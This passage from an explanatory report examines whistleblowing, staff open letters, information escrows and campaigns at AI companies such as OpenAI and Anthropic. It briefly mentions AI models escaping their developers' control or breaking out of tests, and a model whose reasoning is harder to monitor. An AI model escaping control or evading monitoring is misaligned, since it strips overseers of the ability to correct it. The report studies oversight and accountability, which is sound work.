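These are good arguments for investigating but weaker ones for dismissal, which OpenAI chose over a warning even though it says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If the researchers broke unclear rules while doing their assigned work, clearer rules and a new channel would have protected the company's secrets just as well. If they knowingly gave away a valuable method, few companies would have kept them. Details of the breach would help to show which happened, but they have not been disclosed.

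An investigation would be easier to trust if the people the employees had criticised didn't run it. An outside lawyer or a board committee could read the evidence in confidence, compare the punishment with those in similar cases and publish only a conclusion, without revealing trade secrets. OpenAI called its investigation "thorough" but did not announce any such review of the dismissals.

### Testing for a chilling effect

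The researchers warn in their letter that dismissals like theirs are "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". A chilling effect occurs when remaining staff stop doing something permitted, such as raising a concern, because they have seen what happened to someone else. In principle, the company's own records could be used to test whether the dismissals have had this effect.

The evidence that staff are afraid to speak is thin so far. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had said they were afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He is in a position to hear this, but he has a stake in the dispute, and those colleagues haven't spoken for themselves. Zvi noticed that nobody still at OpenAI had commented publicly. Fear would explain that, but so would respect for former colleagues' privacy or uncertainty about who was right. Pamela Mishkin,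 formerly of OpenAI, warned current staff that the company could fire them at any moment. Her warning may discourage people from speaking, whether or not the dismissals were fair.

Employees' behavior would be better evidence. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that the factors they studied were more closely related to people's intentions to blow the whistle than to whether they did, so a survey in which staff say they would now keep quiet might exaggerate the effect.

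| What to count | What a chilling effect predicts | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns that staff raise by name | Fewer after the dismissals | Fewer risky tests, because OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models |
| Anonymous reports as a share of all reports | A larger share | Better publicity for the hotline |
| Approved conversations with evaluators | Fewer, shorter or more often with a lawyer present | New contracts that change how evaluators work |
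| Critical posts by current staff | Fewer, especially from safety teams | The public moves on to another subject |

A comparison with another company would help to separate these explanations. Suppose OpenAI staff raised 40 concerns by name in the three months before the dismissals and 24 in the three months after, while the number at a similar company fell by 10%, from 30 to 27. Without the dismissals, OpenAI's number might also have fallen by 10%, to 36. The estimated effect of the dismissals would then be 12 fewer concerns, a third of the expected number.

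With numbers this small, the gap could easily be due to chance. If all four numbers were ten times as large, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The comparison would also underestimate the effect of the dismissals if they frightened people at the other company, which is plausible in an industry where researchers know one another and change jobs often.

The number of leaks also doesn't show whether the dismissals frightened employees. The Axios story about unreleased models appeared almost two months after the dismissals, so some insiders were still willing to talk to reporters. But frightened employees may stop raising concerns under their own names or speaking to evaluators through approved channels, and instead turn to journalists who will keep their names secret. In that case, a dismissal meant to protect confidential information could lead to more leaks.

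## How employees act together

OpenAI dismissed three researchers in one afternoon, but no AI company could easily dismiss several hundred. An employee who would never criticise a launch alone may therefore sign a letter with 300 names on it. But someone has to risk signing first, without knowing whether anybody will follow. If everyone waits, the letter never appears, even when most of the staff agree with it.

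### Why a letter can stop at one signature

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter built a simple model of this problem. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

Suppose ten employees would each sign a letter about rushed safety tests once a certain number of colleagues had signed, and this threshold is different for each employee, from 0 to 9. The employee with threshold 0 signs first. The employee with threshold 1 signs next, which brings the total to the two signatures that the employee with threshold 2 needs, and so on until all ten have signed.

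Now suppose the employee who needed to see one signature needs two instead, perhaps because she has just taken out a mortgage. The other nine haven't changed. The first employee still signs, but no one else does, because they all need to see at least two signatures.

| Signatures so far | People willing to have signed by then, thresholds 0 to 9 | The same, after the 1 becomes a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
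| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

The letter gains signatures only while more people are willing to sign than have already signed. In the second group, it stops at one signature, although many people would sign once there were two.

The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, so the two groups feel almost the same about the letter. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which every member of a group would act after seeing one other person do so, but nobody will go first, so nothing happens. An executive who saw no letter could therefore be wrong to conclude that the staff were content. Granovetter warned against this kind of inference, because nobody can work out what a group will do just by counting its members' preferences.

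Real people are less predictable than this, and Macy and Evtushenko reran the model with people who sometimes act before enough others have joined, or hold back when enough have. At one of the levels of randomness they used, each of the two employees who want to see two signatures would have about a 12% chance of signing after seeing one. In each round, the chance that at least one of them signed, restarting the signing, would then be roughly 22%. The effects of this randomness grew with the size of the group, so a company of several thousand may be more likely than a team of ten to contain somebody who signs on impulse. However, Macy and Evtushenko only simulated these people, and Granovetter's article didn't test the model on real groups either.

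Employees also have to know how many others have signed. Someone who discusses a letter only with her own team may know of two supporters when 200 people at the company have signed. Organisers can largely avoid this problem by collecting names privately and publishing them together. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement about slowing AI development, launched with 1,134 signatories after Bloomberg had reported that it was circulating. Readers of the published list couldn't tell who had signed first.

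### How an information escrow works

An information escrow makes this kind of private collection more formal. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, developed the idea mainly for victims of sexual harassment at universities, but they also suggested it for whistleblowers in companies and government. At an AI company, it might work like this:

1. An engineer who saw a manager hide a failed safety test writes down what happened and deposits the report with a neutral holder, who shows it to nobody.
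2. Her instructions set a matching condition, such as a second report about the same manager and the same test.
3. If a matching report arrives, the holder releases both to a recipient named in the instructions, such as the board or a regulator. If none arrives, her report stays locked.

The engineer doesn't have to face the company alone. When she deposits her report, she doesn't know whether it is the first or the one that will trigger the release. Ayres and Unkovic point out that not knowing this makes matching reports more believable. Someone who accuses a manager after reading about him in a newspaper may be copying the first accuser, but depositors can't copy each other's reports unless they have colluded. If two people independently describe the same altered spreadsheet, they are probably telling the truth.

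The same method can get all ten signatures for the letter that stopped at one when employees signed openly. Suppose each of the ten employees privately tells a holder how many others must sign before they will. The holder looks for the largest group in which everyone's condition is met. That group includes all ten, because even the most cautious employee wanted only nine others to sign.

But an escrow can also reduce the number of complaints that reach anyone. Suppose each person who knows about the hidden test has a 5% chance of reporting it directly, or a 30% chance of depositing a report if an escrow replaces direct reporting. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that people decide independently.

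| People who know | Chance of at least one direct report | Chance of release if two reports must match | Chance of release if three must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 5 | 23% | 47% | 16% |
| 10 | 40% | 85% | 62% |

If five people know about the test, an escrow that requires two reports doubles the chance, compared with direct reporting, that somebody in authority hears about it. The escrow does slightly worse than direct reporting when only two people know, because both have to come forward. Requiring three reports means each source comes forward with at least two others, but it makes release much less likely. Ayres and Unkovic therefore expect escrows to work best when people report too little and more than one person is likely to know about the wrongdoing. They would also let depositors change their minds and complain directly.

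Two reports can also appear to match but describe different events. Two engineers might both write that a manager "ignored test results" when they mean different models. If the holder releases both reports, each engineer loses her secrecy, and neither can confirm the other's account. A dishonest manager might also deposit a false report to find out whether anyone else has complained.

An escrow, like an anonymous hotline, gives members of a tiny team little protection once the holder releases the reports. The holder's files also list the company's critics, so one hacker, court order or disloyal employee could expose them all. Depositing a report may itself break a confidentiality agreement, because the holder is an outsider.

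Waiting for a match is most dangerous in an emergency. If a company plans to start a risky training run on Friday, a report that needs a match may still be locked when the run begins. Ayres and Unkovic want the holder to have little discretion. This protects depositors from a holder who changes the terms, but it also stops the holder from releasing an urgent report early. An escrow therefore seems better suited to reporting a pattern of concealment than an immediate danger.

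### Organisations that help AI insiders

Psst, a nonprofit for people in technology and government, offers a "digital safe" that works much like an information escrow. Insiders can deposit what they know, and Psst looks for others with similar concerns and provides legal help. A lawyer who reads two reports may notice that they concern different events, a difference that automatic matching could miss. But depositors then have to trust the lawyer as well as the software.

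AIWI helps at an earlier stage, when an insider isn't sure whether a concern is serious. Through its Third Opinion service, the insider can anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. AIWI helps the insider word the question and find suitable experts. The answer may show that the concern is groundless, or that it is serious enough to justify finding a lawyer.

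Other groups work with whistleblowers in many industries. Whistleblower Aid provided lawyers for Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents in 2021, and The Signals Network offers legal, psychological and practical support. Some insiders find their own lawyers. Lawrence Lessig of Harvard, for example, represented the *Right to Warn* group without charge.

Reliable figures on how many AI insiders use these services are hard to find, though AIWI's survey suggests that few insiders could name such a service. Even a precise count would be hard to interpret, because low use could mean that insiders have few serious concerns, don't know where to go, or are afraid to ask.

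### The main staff letters

Most collective action at AI companies has been more public than an escrow. The table compares the main letters since 2023.

| Letter | Main demand | Signatures | Anonymous | How organisers checked them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | The board brings back Sam Altman and resigns | 738 of about 770 staff | None known | Unclear |
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | Four commitments on criticism and reporting | 13 | 6 | Unclear |
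| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI refuse certain military uses of AI | Over 200 at first, nearly 1,000 later | About half when there were 450 | Verified as current employees, method unclear |
| Google staff letter, April 2026 | Google refuses classified military work | Over 560 | Unclear | Unclear |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government supports work on ways to slow AI development | 1,134 at launch | 267 at launch | Unclear |

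The 2023 letter was about who should run OpenAI. After the board removed Altman, almost the entire staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within a week. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to remove him. Transformer names four people who appear not to have signed, all known for their concerns about safety: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike. But Leike called on the board to resign, so people who didn't sign didn't necessarily support the board.

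*A Right to Warn* appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI promised to stop enforcing most of its non-disparagement agreements. The signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked companies to make four commitments:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity
- to give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
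- to support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth commitment goes furthest, because it would leave staff free to go public until an adequate anonymous process exists. The signatories accepted that staff should start with such a process once there is one. Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still worked there were all anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

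In February 2026, the US Defense Department was pressing Anthropic to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which the company had ruled out. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded by signing "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to refuse the same demands. It described a coordination problem between companies, saying that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the Thursday before its report.

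The open letter later passed 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* eventually put the total at almost a thousand. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company.

Staff sent several other letters about the same dispute. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* describes a broader appeal to the leaders of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, in which staff also demanded openness about contracts with immigration agencies.

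In April, Google staff asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. The organisers said hundreds had signed, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The signatories included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They argued that harmful uses could occur without employees' knowledge. If the work is secret, staff can't check whether the company is keeping a narrower promise, such as not to build autonomous weapons.

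*Pacing the Frontier* was the largest of the 2026 letters and the most cautious. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. *Pacing the Frontier* is probably the July petition mentioned in the dismissed OpenAI researchers' letter, although it asked only for the means to slow down.

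*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), copies the public list as it stood on launch day. The list had 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from smaller companies. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned six weeks later. Willison gives a later total of 1,324.

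These counts don't cleanly separate named from anonymous signatories. Some people counted as named appear under a single name, and an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said he had signed with his real name but the organisers preferred his pseudonym. The organisers evidently knew who he was, but readers of the list can't tell how carefully anyone checked the other names.

### What a signature count shows about staff opinion

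thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Trask took the signature counts from the website and the staff numbers from LinkedIn. These percentages are rough. If OpenAI had 4,500 employees, a figure published earlier in 2026, rather than the 10,473 Trask found, its share would be almost 8%. The DeepMind estimate also seems to divide signatures from all of Google by the staff of one part of it.

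Under any of these estimates, most employees didn't sign. Some may have disagreed, but others may have missed the letter, had no firm view or feared the consequences. A count of signatures therefore can't show whether most staff support or oppose a letter.

The signatures also don't show what the signatories want. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But David Clyde, a signatory at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to slow development could do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a careful plan to a sudden reaction to a crisis.

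The statement's vague wording made this possible. thezvi, who supports it, argues that the text contains as much meaning as it could without losing important signatories. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares objected that "emerging risks" could refer to models that break out of tests or to the end of humanity. A more explicit text would probably have attracted fewer signatories, but readers would have known more about what each of them believed.

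Employers can also make signing safer or even attractive. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. Suppose half the staff of an invented 1,000-person company agree with a letter. If the chief executive dislikes it, perhaps 6% of those who agree will sign and nobody else will, which makes 30 signatures. If the chief executive signs it, perhaps 20% of those who agree will join, along with 8% of the others, who want to please the boss or follow their team. That makes 140 signatures, more than four times as many, although nobody has changed their mind and 40 of the signers don't agree with the letter.

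This may explain part of the difference between Anthropic and Meta. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Signing probably took more nerve at Meta, and a signature from there is probably better evidence of the person's own view. But Anthropic may also attract more people who worry about AI, so its higher share could reflect a real difference in opinion.

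Because chief executives signed the statement and their companies endorsed it, it is partly corporate lobbying and can't be counted simply as staff dissent. Critics suspect the large companies of seeking rules that keep smaller competitors out, though the statement alone can't show whether they are. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies' leaders "could just stop", as The Next Web reports. But a company that stops alone may lose to less careful rivals, which is the problem the statement describes.

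Social pressure was probably much stronger at OpenAI in 2023. Once 738 of 770 people had signed, colleagues could easily notice the remaining 32. Staff also stood to lose money if the company collapsed, because it had been preparing a share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion. So the first few hundred signatures are better evidence of what people thought than the last few hundred, because by then refusing was riskier than signing.

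The share of anonymous signatures may reflect fear of repercussions at work. About 24% of signatures were anonymous on *Pacing the Frontier*, which two employers endorsed, and about half were on "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked employers to defy the government. Some people may have signed anonymously to avoid online abuse or trouble outside work, so the share is at best a rough measure of that fear.

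To learn what staff believe, someone would have to survey a random sample and keep their answers confidential. If 400 randomly chosen employees all answered honestly, the result would usually be within about five percentage points of the true share of staff who hold a given view. A letter can help people act even though it doesn't provide such an estimate. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that people in rival companies and countries can coordinate once they see that the others share their concern.

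### Why companies listen to some workers more than others

Top machine-learning researchers are scarce. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers raised some pay packages to hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. If someone leading a crucial part of the next model leaves, the company may lose months of work and a rival may gain an advantage, so even a quiet threat to resign can matter. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's policy positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology.

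Employees' threat to leave is stronger when they have somewhere to go together. When OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in 2023, they had an offer of jobs from Microsoft, which had the money and computing power to employ them. Without that offer, each person would have had to look for a job alone, and the company might have guessed that many would stay.

Having scarce skills doesn't protect all researchers equally. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang even though they were well-known specialists. A company may decide that it can do without a particular safety researcher more easily than someone who makes its models more capable. Recruiters, lawyers and office staff are usually easier to replace, but when they sign a joint letter, they benefit from the bargaining power of the researchers who also sign it.

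Contractors have much less of this power. From 2021 to 2022, 51 data workers in Nairobi worked on ChatGPT through the outsourcing company Sama. They reviewed violent and graphic material for less than $2 an hour. Workers later alleged lasting psychological harm and said they had not been told enough about what the work involved. OpenAI could end the contract without dismissing anyone itself. Each worker also saw only a small part of the system, which made it harder to show the public what the whole project was doing.

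Data workers who are easy to replace can gain bargaining power by acting together. In May 2023, 150 people who had worked for subcontractors of OpenAI, Meta and TikTok formed the African Content Moderators Union. A union can organise a strike, but the company may respond by moving the work to another supplier or country. An OpenAI researcher who leaves can take rare knowledge to a competitor, an option that few data workers have.

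The researchers' advantage may not last either, because the companies are trying to automate much of their work. According to Nolan, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude was already writing most of the code merged into its codebase. Alex Cloud, an Anthropic researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, said he no longer writes code and instead gives Claude high-level instructions to run experiments. If companies need fewer people to build the next model, they will have less reason to fear losing researchers.

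## How disclosures lead to campaigns and to change

Researchers who are hard to replace can put pressure on a company by threatening to leave, but most disclosures need help from other people before a company changes anything. First, someone publishes a document or an account. Outsiders then check it and explain why it matters, and people the company depends on start to press the company. The company may deny the claim, promise to change or actually change. A disclosure can fail at any of these stages. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts reached the Securities and Exchange Commission, but its exhibits stayed confidential, so campaigners had little evidence they could use.

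### Customers, investors and lawmakers

Customers can protest by cancelling their subscriptions. In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to drop ChatGPT because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given millions to a group supporting Donald Trump, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. Cancelling takes little effort, but OpenAI can't easily tell whether a customer left in protest or simply switched to a rival.

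Investors matter more as the companies get closer to going public. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing public offerings in October 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its main risks, so a leak that contradicts this description could lead to lawsuits. But investors may want fewer safety rules, because rules that delay new models can reduce profits.

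Lawmakers can ask questions in public. On the day OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers became public, Greg Casar promised to send the company "a demand for transparency", Common Dreams reported. He and his colleagues sent the letter four weeks later. OpenAI didn't have to answer, because members of the minority party generally can't compel a company to do so. Democrats then won both houses of Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027.

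Attention from Congress doesn't always produce a law. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) wrote that warnings from a resigning Anthropic researcher had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. But senators were already working on the bill she covered, so the resignation may at most have sped it up.

### Watchdogs and protesters

Outside groups can also campaign without a new leak. In June 2025 The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published *The OpenAI Files*. It collects court records, news reports, company documents and statements by former staff, sorted by subject, including safety practices, conflicts of interest and the conduct of OpenAI's leaders.

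A collection like this makes old disclosures more useful, because a reporter or state official who hears about one broken promise can quickly look up others. The compilers were looking for concerns, though, so their collection can show that something happened at OpenAI but not whether OpenAI is worse than a company nobody has examined as closely.

The collection's effect on OpenAI is hard to isolate. One of the collection's main subjects was OpenAI's restructuring plan. OpenAI had announced in May 2025, a month before the collection appeared, that its nonprofit would keep control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The two officials negotiated further conditions before the restructuring closed in October.

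The Midas Project also compares companies' promises with what they do later. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, California's law on transparency at frontier AI companies, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The dispute was about the wording of a public document, so no insider had to take a risk to start it.

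Stop AI, formed in Oakland in 2024, uses protest and civil disobedience to seek a ban on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical technology that would match people at most intellectual work. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 the San Francisco Public Defender's Office had a subpoena connected to the members' trial delivered to Sam Altman while he was on stage at a public event.

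Blocking a company's door can lead to a trial and news coverage, but it gives the public no new facts about what the company is doing. It can also make critics easier to treat as a security problem. In late 2025 a leader of Stop AI said that a co-founder had punched him during a dispute about the organisation. The group expelled the co-founder, who disappeared days later. Stop AI then warned the police and OpenAI that he might be planning an attack, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack took place. Stop AI acted responsibly in giving the warning, but the episode might still make OpenAI employees reluctant to be seen with outside activists.

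### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional company, and OpenAI countersued. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring, including The Midas Project and Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, which Encode was then supporting, including messages to lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said the company had asked for a list of the journalists, congressional offices, former employees and others his group had talked to about the restructuring. Both men said Musk did not fund their groups, and Calvin accused OpenAI of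 using the lawsuit to intimidate critics.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position without fully disclosing its funding. He said this gave OpenAI good reason to ask whether Musk was coordinating with his supposedly independent allies. He also said it was normal for a deputy to deliver a subpoena, and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great", and that saying so might put his career at risk.

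The questions about Musk's money were plausibly relevant to the lawsuit. It is less clear why the company needed messages about a state bill or the names of journalists. Even if OpenAI only wanted to defend itself, answering or contesting a subpoena can cost a small nonprofit a lot in lawyers' fees. The demands also affect insiders directly, because an employee who speaks to a watchdog in confidence knows that a court might later order it to hand over their messages.

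### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Critics immediately compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which representatives of both parties had introduced in July.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent harm of more than $1 billion, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, writes that the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Wiblin adds that a stop order would expire after 45 days, and the government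 would then have to prove its whole case again.

The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The judge would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer and its users. Calvin pointed out that the draft didn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

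The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic had endorsed one of those laws, SB 53, though it said in the endorsement that it would prefer federal rules. Another passage seemed intended to stop states from suspending dangerous models themselves, but Wiblin notes that a drafting error left it unconnected to the section that overrides state law, so states would technically have kept that power.

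Some critics were people Anthropic might have expected to support it. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law, said the draft fell short of the company's own June framework. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that he had published quickly partly so that Anthropic's employees could read the bill and ask about it.

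But the draft wasn't weaker than the FRONTIER Act in every way. Hashim praised its rules on security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" overall and liked its rules on auditors' access to information. The former White House AI adviser David Sacks objected that the draft could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT. Sacks was complaining about how many companies the bill would cover, and the safety groups about how hard it would be to stop a model, so criticism from both doesn't show that Anthropic had found the right balance.

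Two days after the leak, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, published a statement defending the draft as an early version meant to get feedback. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces much of it.

| Subject | Main objection | Cimino's defence | What he promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | The draft overrides them without a strong federal replacement | Federal rules should override state law only narrowly, and some in Congress won't support a bill that leaves state law untouched | Clearer wording that lets states set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model |
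| Blocking a model | The government has to prove too much | The power is substantial and needs protection against abuse | More discussion, but no specific change |
| Size of the harm | The Hugging Face attack would not have qualified | The figures come from California law | To reconsider the figures |
| Evaluators | They need no licence and the companies pay them, so they may compete to be lenient | Anthropic is learning from its own experience with evaluators | New proposals, including ways to stop companies from choosing the easiest evaluator |

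The hardest disagreement is over the government's power to block models. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents might be impossible to undo. Anthropic has reason to fear that power. According to CNA, the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks in June. Bullock thought limiting these powers might make sense if Anthropic didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

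Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general ask the same federal court for an order, so that the court could stop a dangerous model even if the Commerce Secretary did nothing. This seems like a sensible compromise, since a judge would still decide. It would not help much with Mowshowitz's problem, because the model could keep running while the judge considered the evidence.

The leak clearly caused the promise to revise the bill, since Cimino was answering criticism of the leaked text. There is less evidence that the leak changed the bill itself. No revised draft is publicly known, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary from 5 November, still describes the original terms. Wiblin pointed out that the promised changes wouldn't let states halt a model, which he considers the most important issue.

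The FRONTIER Act has since moved towards the critics' position. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, released a summary of the bill under which stricter state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The outcry over Anthropic's draft may have contributed to the change, but Trahan's party had also just won control of Congress.

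### Brockman's cancelled donation

In 2025 Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, and pledged another $25 million for 2026. By February 2026 the press was reporting that some OpenAI employees were uncomfortable with the size of his political donations. At the end of September the New York Times obtained an internal message in which Brockman said he had "no plans to donate more at this time". Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes his explanation that the group had become a distraction for people at OpenAI.

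This is unusually good evidence about a motive, because Brockman was explaining himself to colleagues rather than to the public. It supports Curi's report that researchers had openly criticised the group and influenced company policy. But "distraction" could also refer to complaints from customers or politicians. According to Mowshowitz, Meta withdrew $25 million from its own political spending at about the same time, which suggests that opposing AI regulation was becoming less attractive in general.

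The cancellation also had a limited effect on the elections. Three weeks later, Reuters reported that Leading the Future was still spending on at least 48 congressional races. The group had already received Brockman's first $25 million and $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

### Seven disclosures and what followed

The last column of the table is a judgement based on how soon the response came, whether it addressed the disclosure directly and whether something else could explain the response.

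| Disclosure or criticism | What followed | Time between | Evidence that one caused the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vox reports OpenAI's exit terms, May 2024 | Altman promises that nobody will lose vested equity, and OpenAI then writes to former staff | 1 day for the promise, 6 for the letter | Strong, although OpenAI said it had noticed the terms a month earlier |
| The exit terms and the *Right to Warn* letter, May and June 2024 | A federal AI whistleblower bill, introduced in May 2025 but not passed | About 12 months | Moderate, because its sponsor had written to OpenAI about the agreements |
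| The same disclosures | California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | About 16 months | Fairly weak, because an earlier California bill already protected whistleblowers |
| Complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, July 2024 | No known enforcement | More than two years so far | None |
| Reports that staff dislike Brockman's donations, February 2026 | He says that he has no plans to give more | About 7 months | Moderate |
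| The Information reports Astra's design, September 2026 | OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor | Less than a week | Weak, because it usually publishes test results with a launch |
| Politico publishes Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Anthropic promises to revise it | 2 days | Strong for the promise, none yet for a new text |

The quickest responses were promises about documents that anyone could read. A company can't easily deny a contract or a draft bill once it is public, and withdrawing a clause is much easier than redesigning a model. New laws took a year or more, and by then many other people had also influenced them. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* says that the exit terms influenced several whistleblower bills, which is plausible, but the case study doesn't trace how any particular clause got into a law.

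### The disclosures nobody remembers

Six of the seven cases in the table led to some response, but this doesn't mean that six out of seven disclosures succeed, because people are more likely to remember a leak that changed a company's policy than one that everybody ignored.

Suppose insiders make 200 disclosures and 20 of them lead to change. Reporters and campaigners remember 18 of the 20 successes, but only 18 of the 180 failures. Anyone who studied only the 36 remembered cases would conclude that half of all disclosures lead to change, when 10% do.

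Ignored internal warnings are also more likely to become public if they turn out to be right, which can make managers look worse at judging risks than they are. The public learned of the two OpenAI employees' emails about weak monitoring only after the attack on Hugging Face. If nothing had gone wrong, the emails would probably still be private.

To avoid this, researchers have to start with a complete set of complaints and then find out what happened next. Nobody has done this for AI companies, but researchers have done it for other industries.

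### What studies of other industries found

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Jaron Wilde, 2017) examined US companies whose employees had complained to the government, alleging retaliation for reporting financial wrongdoing. It compared how these companies' conduct changed with how it changed at similar companies that had faced no complaint. The accused companies became less likely to misreport their finances and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the difference lasted for at least two years.

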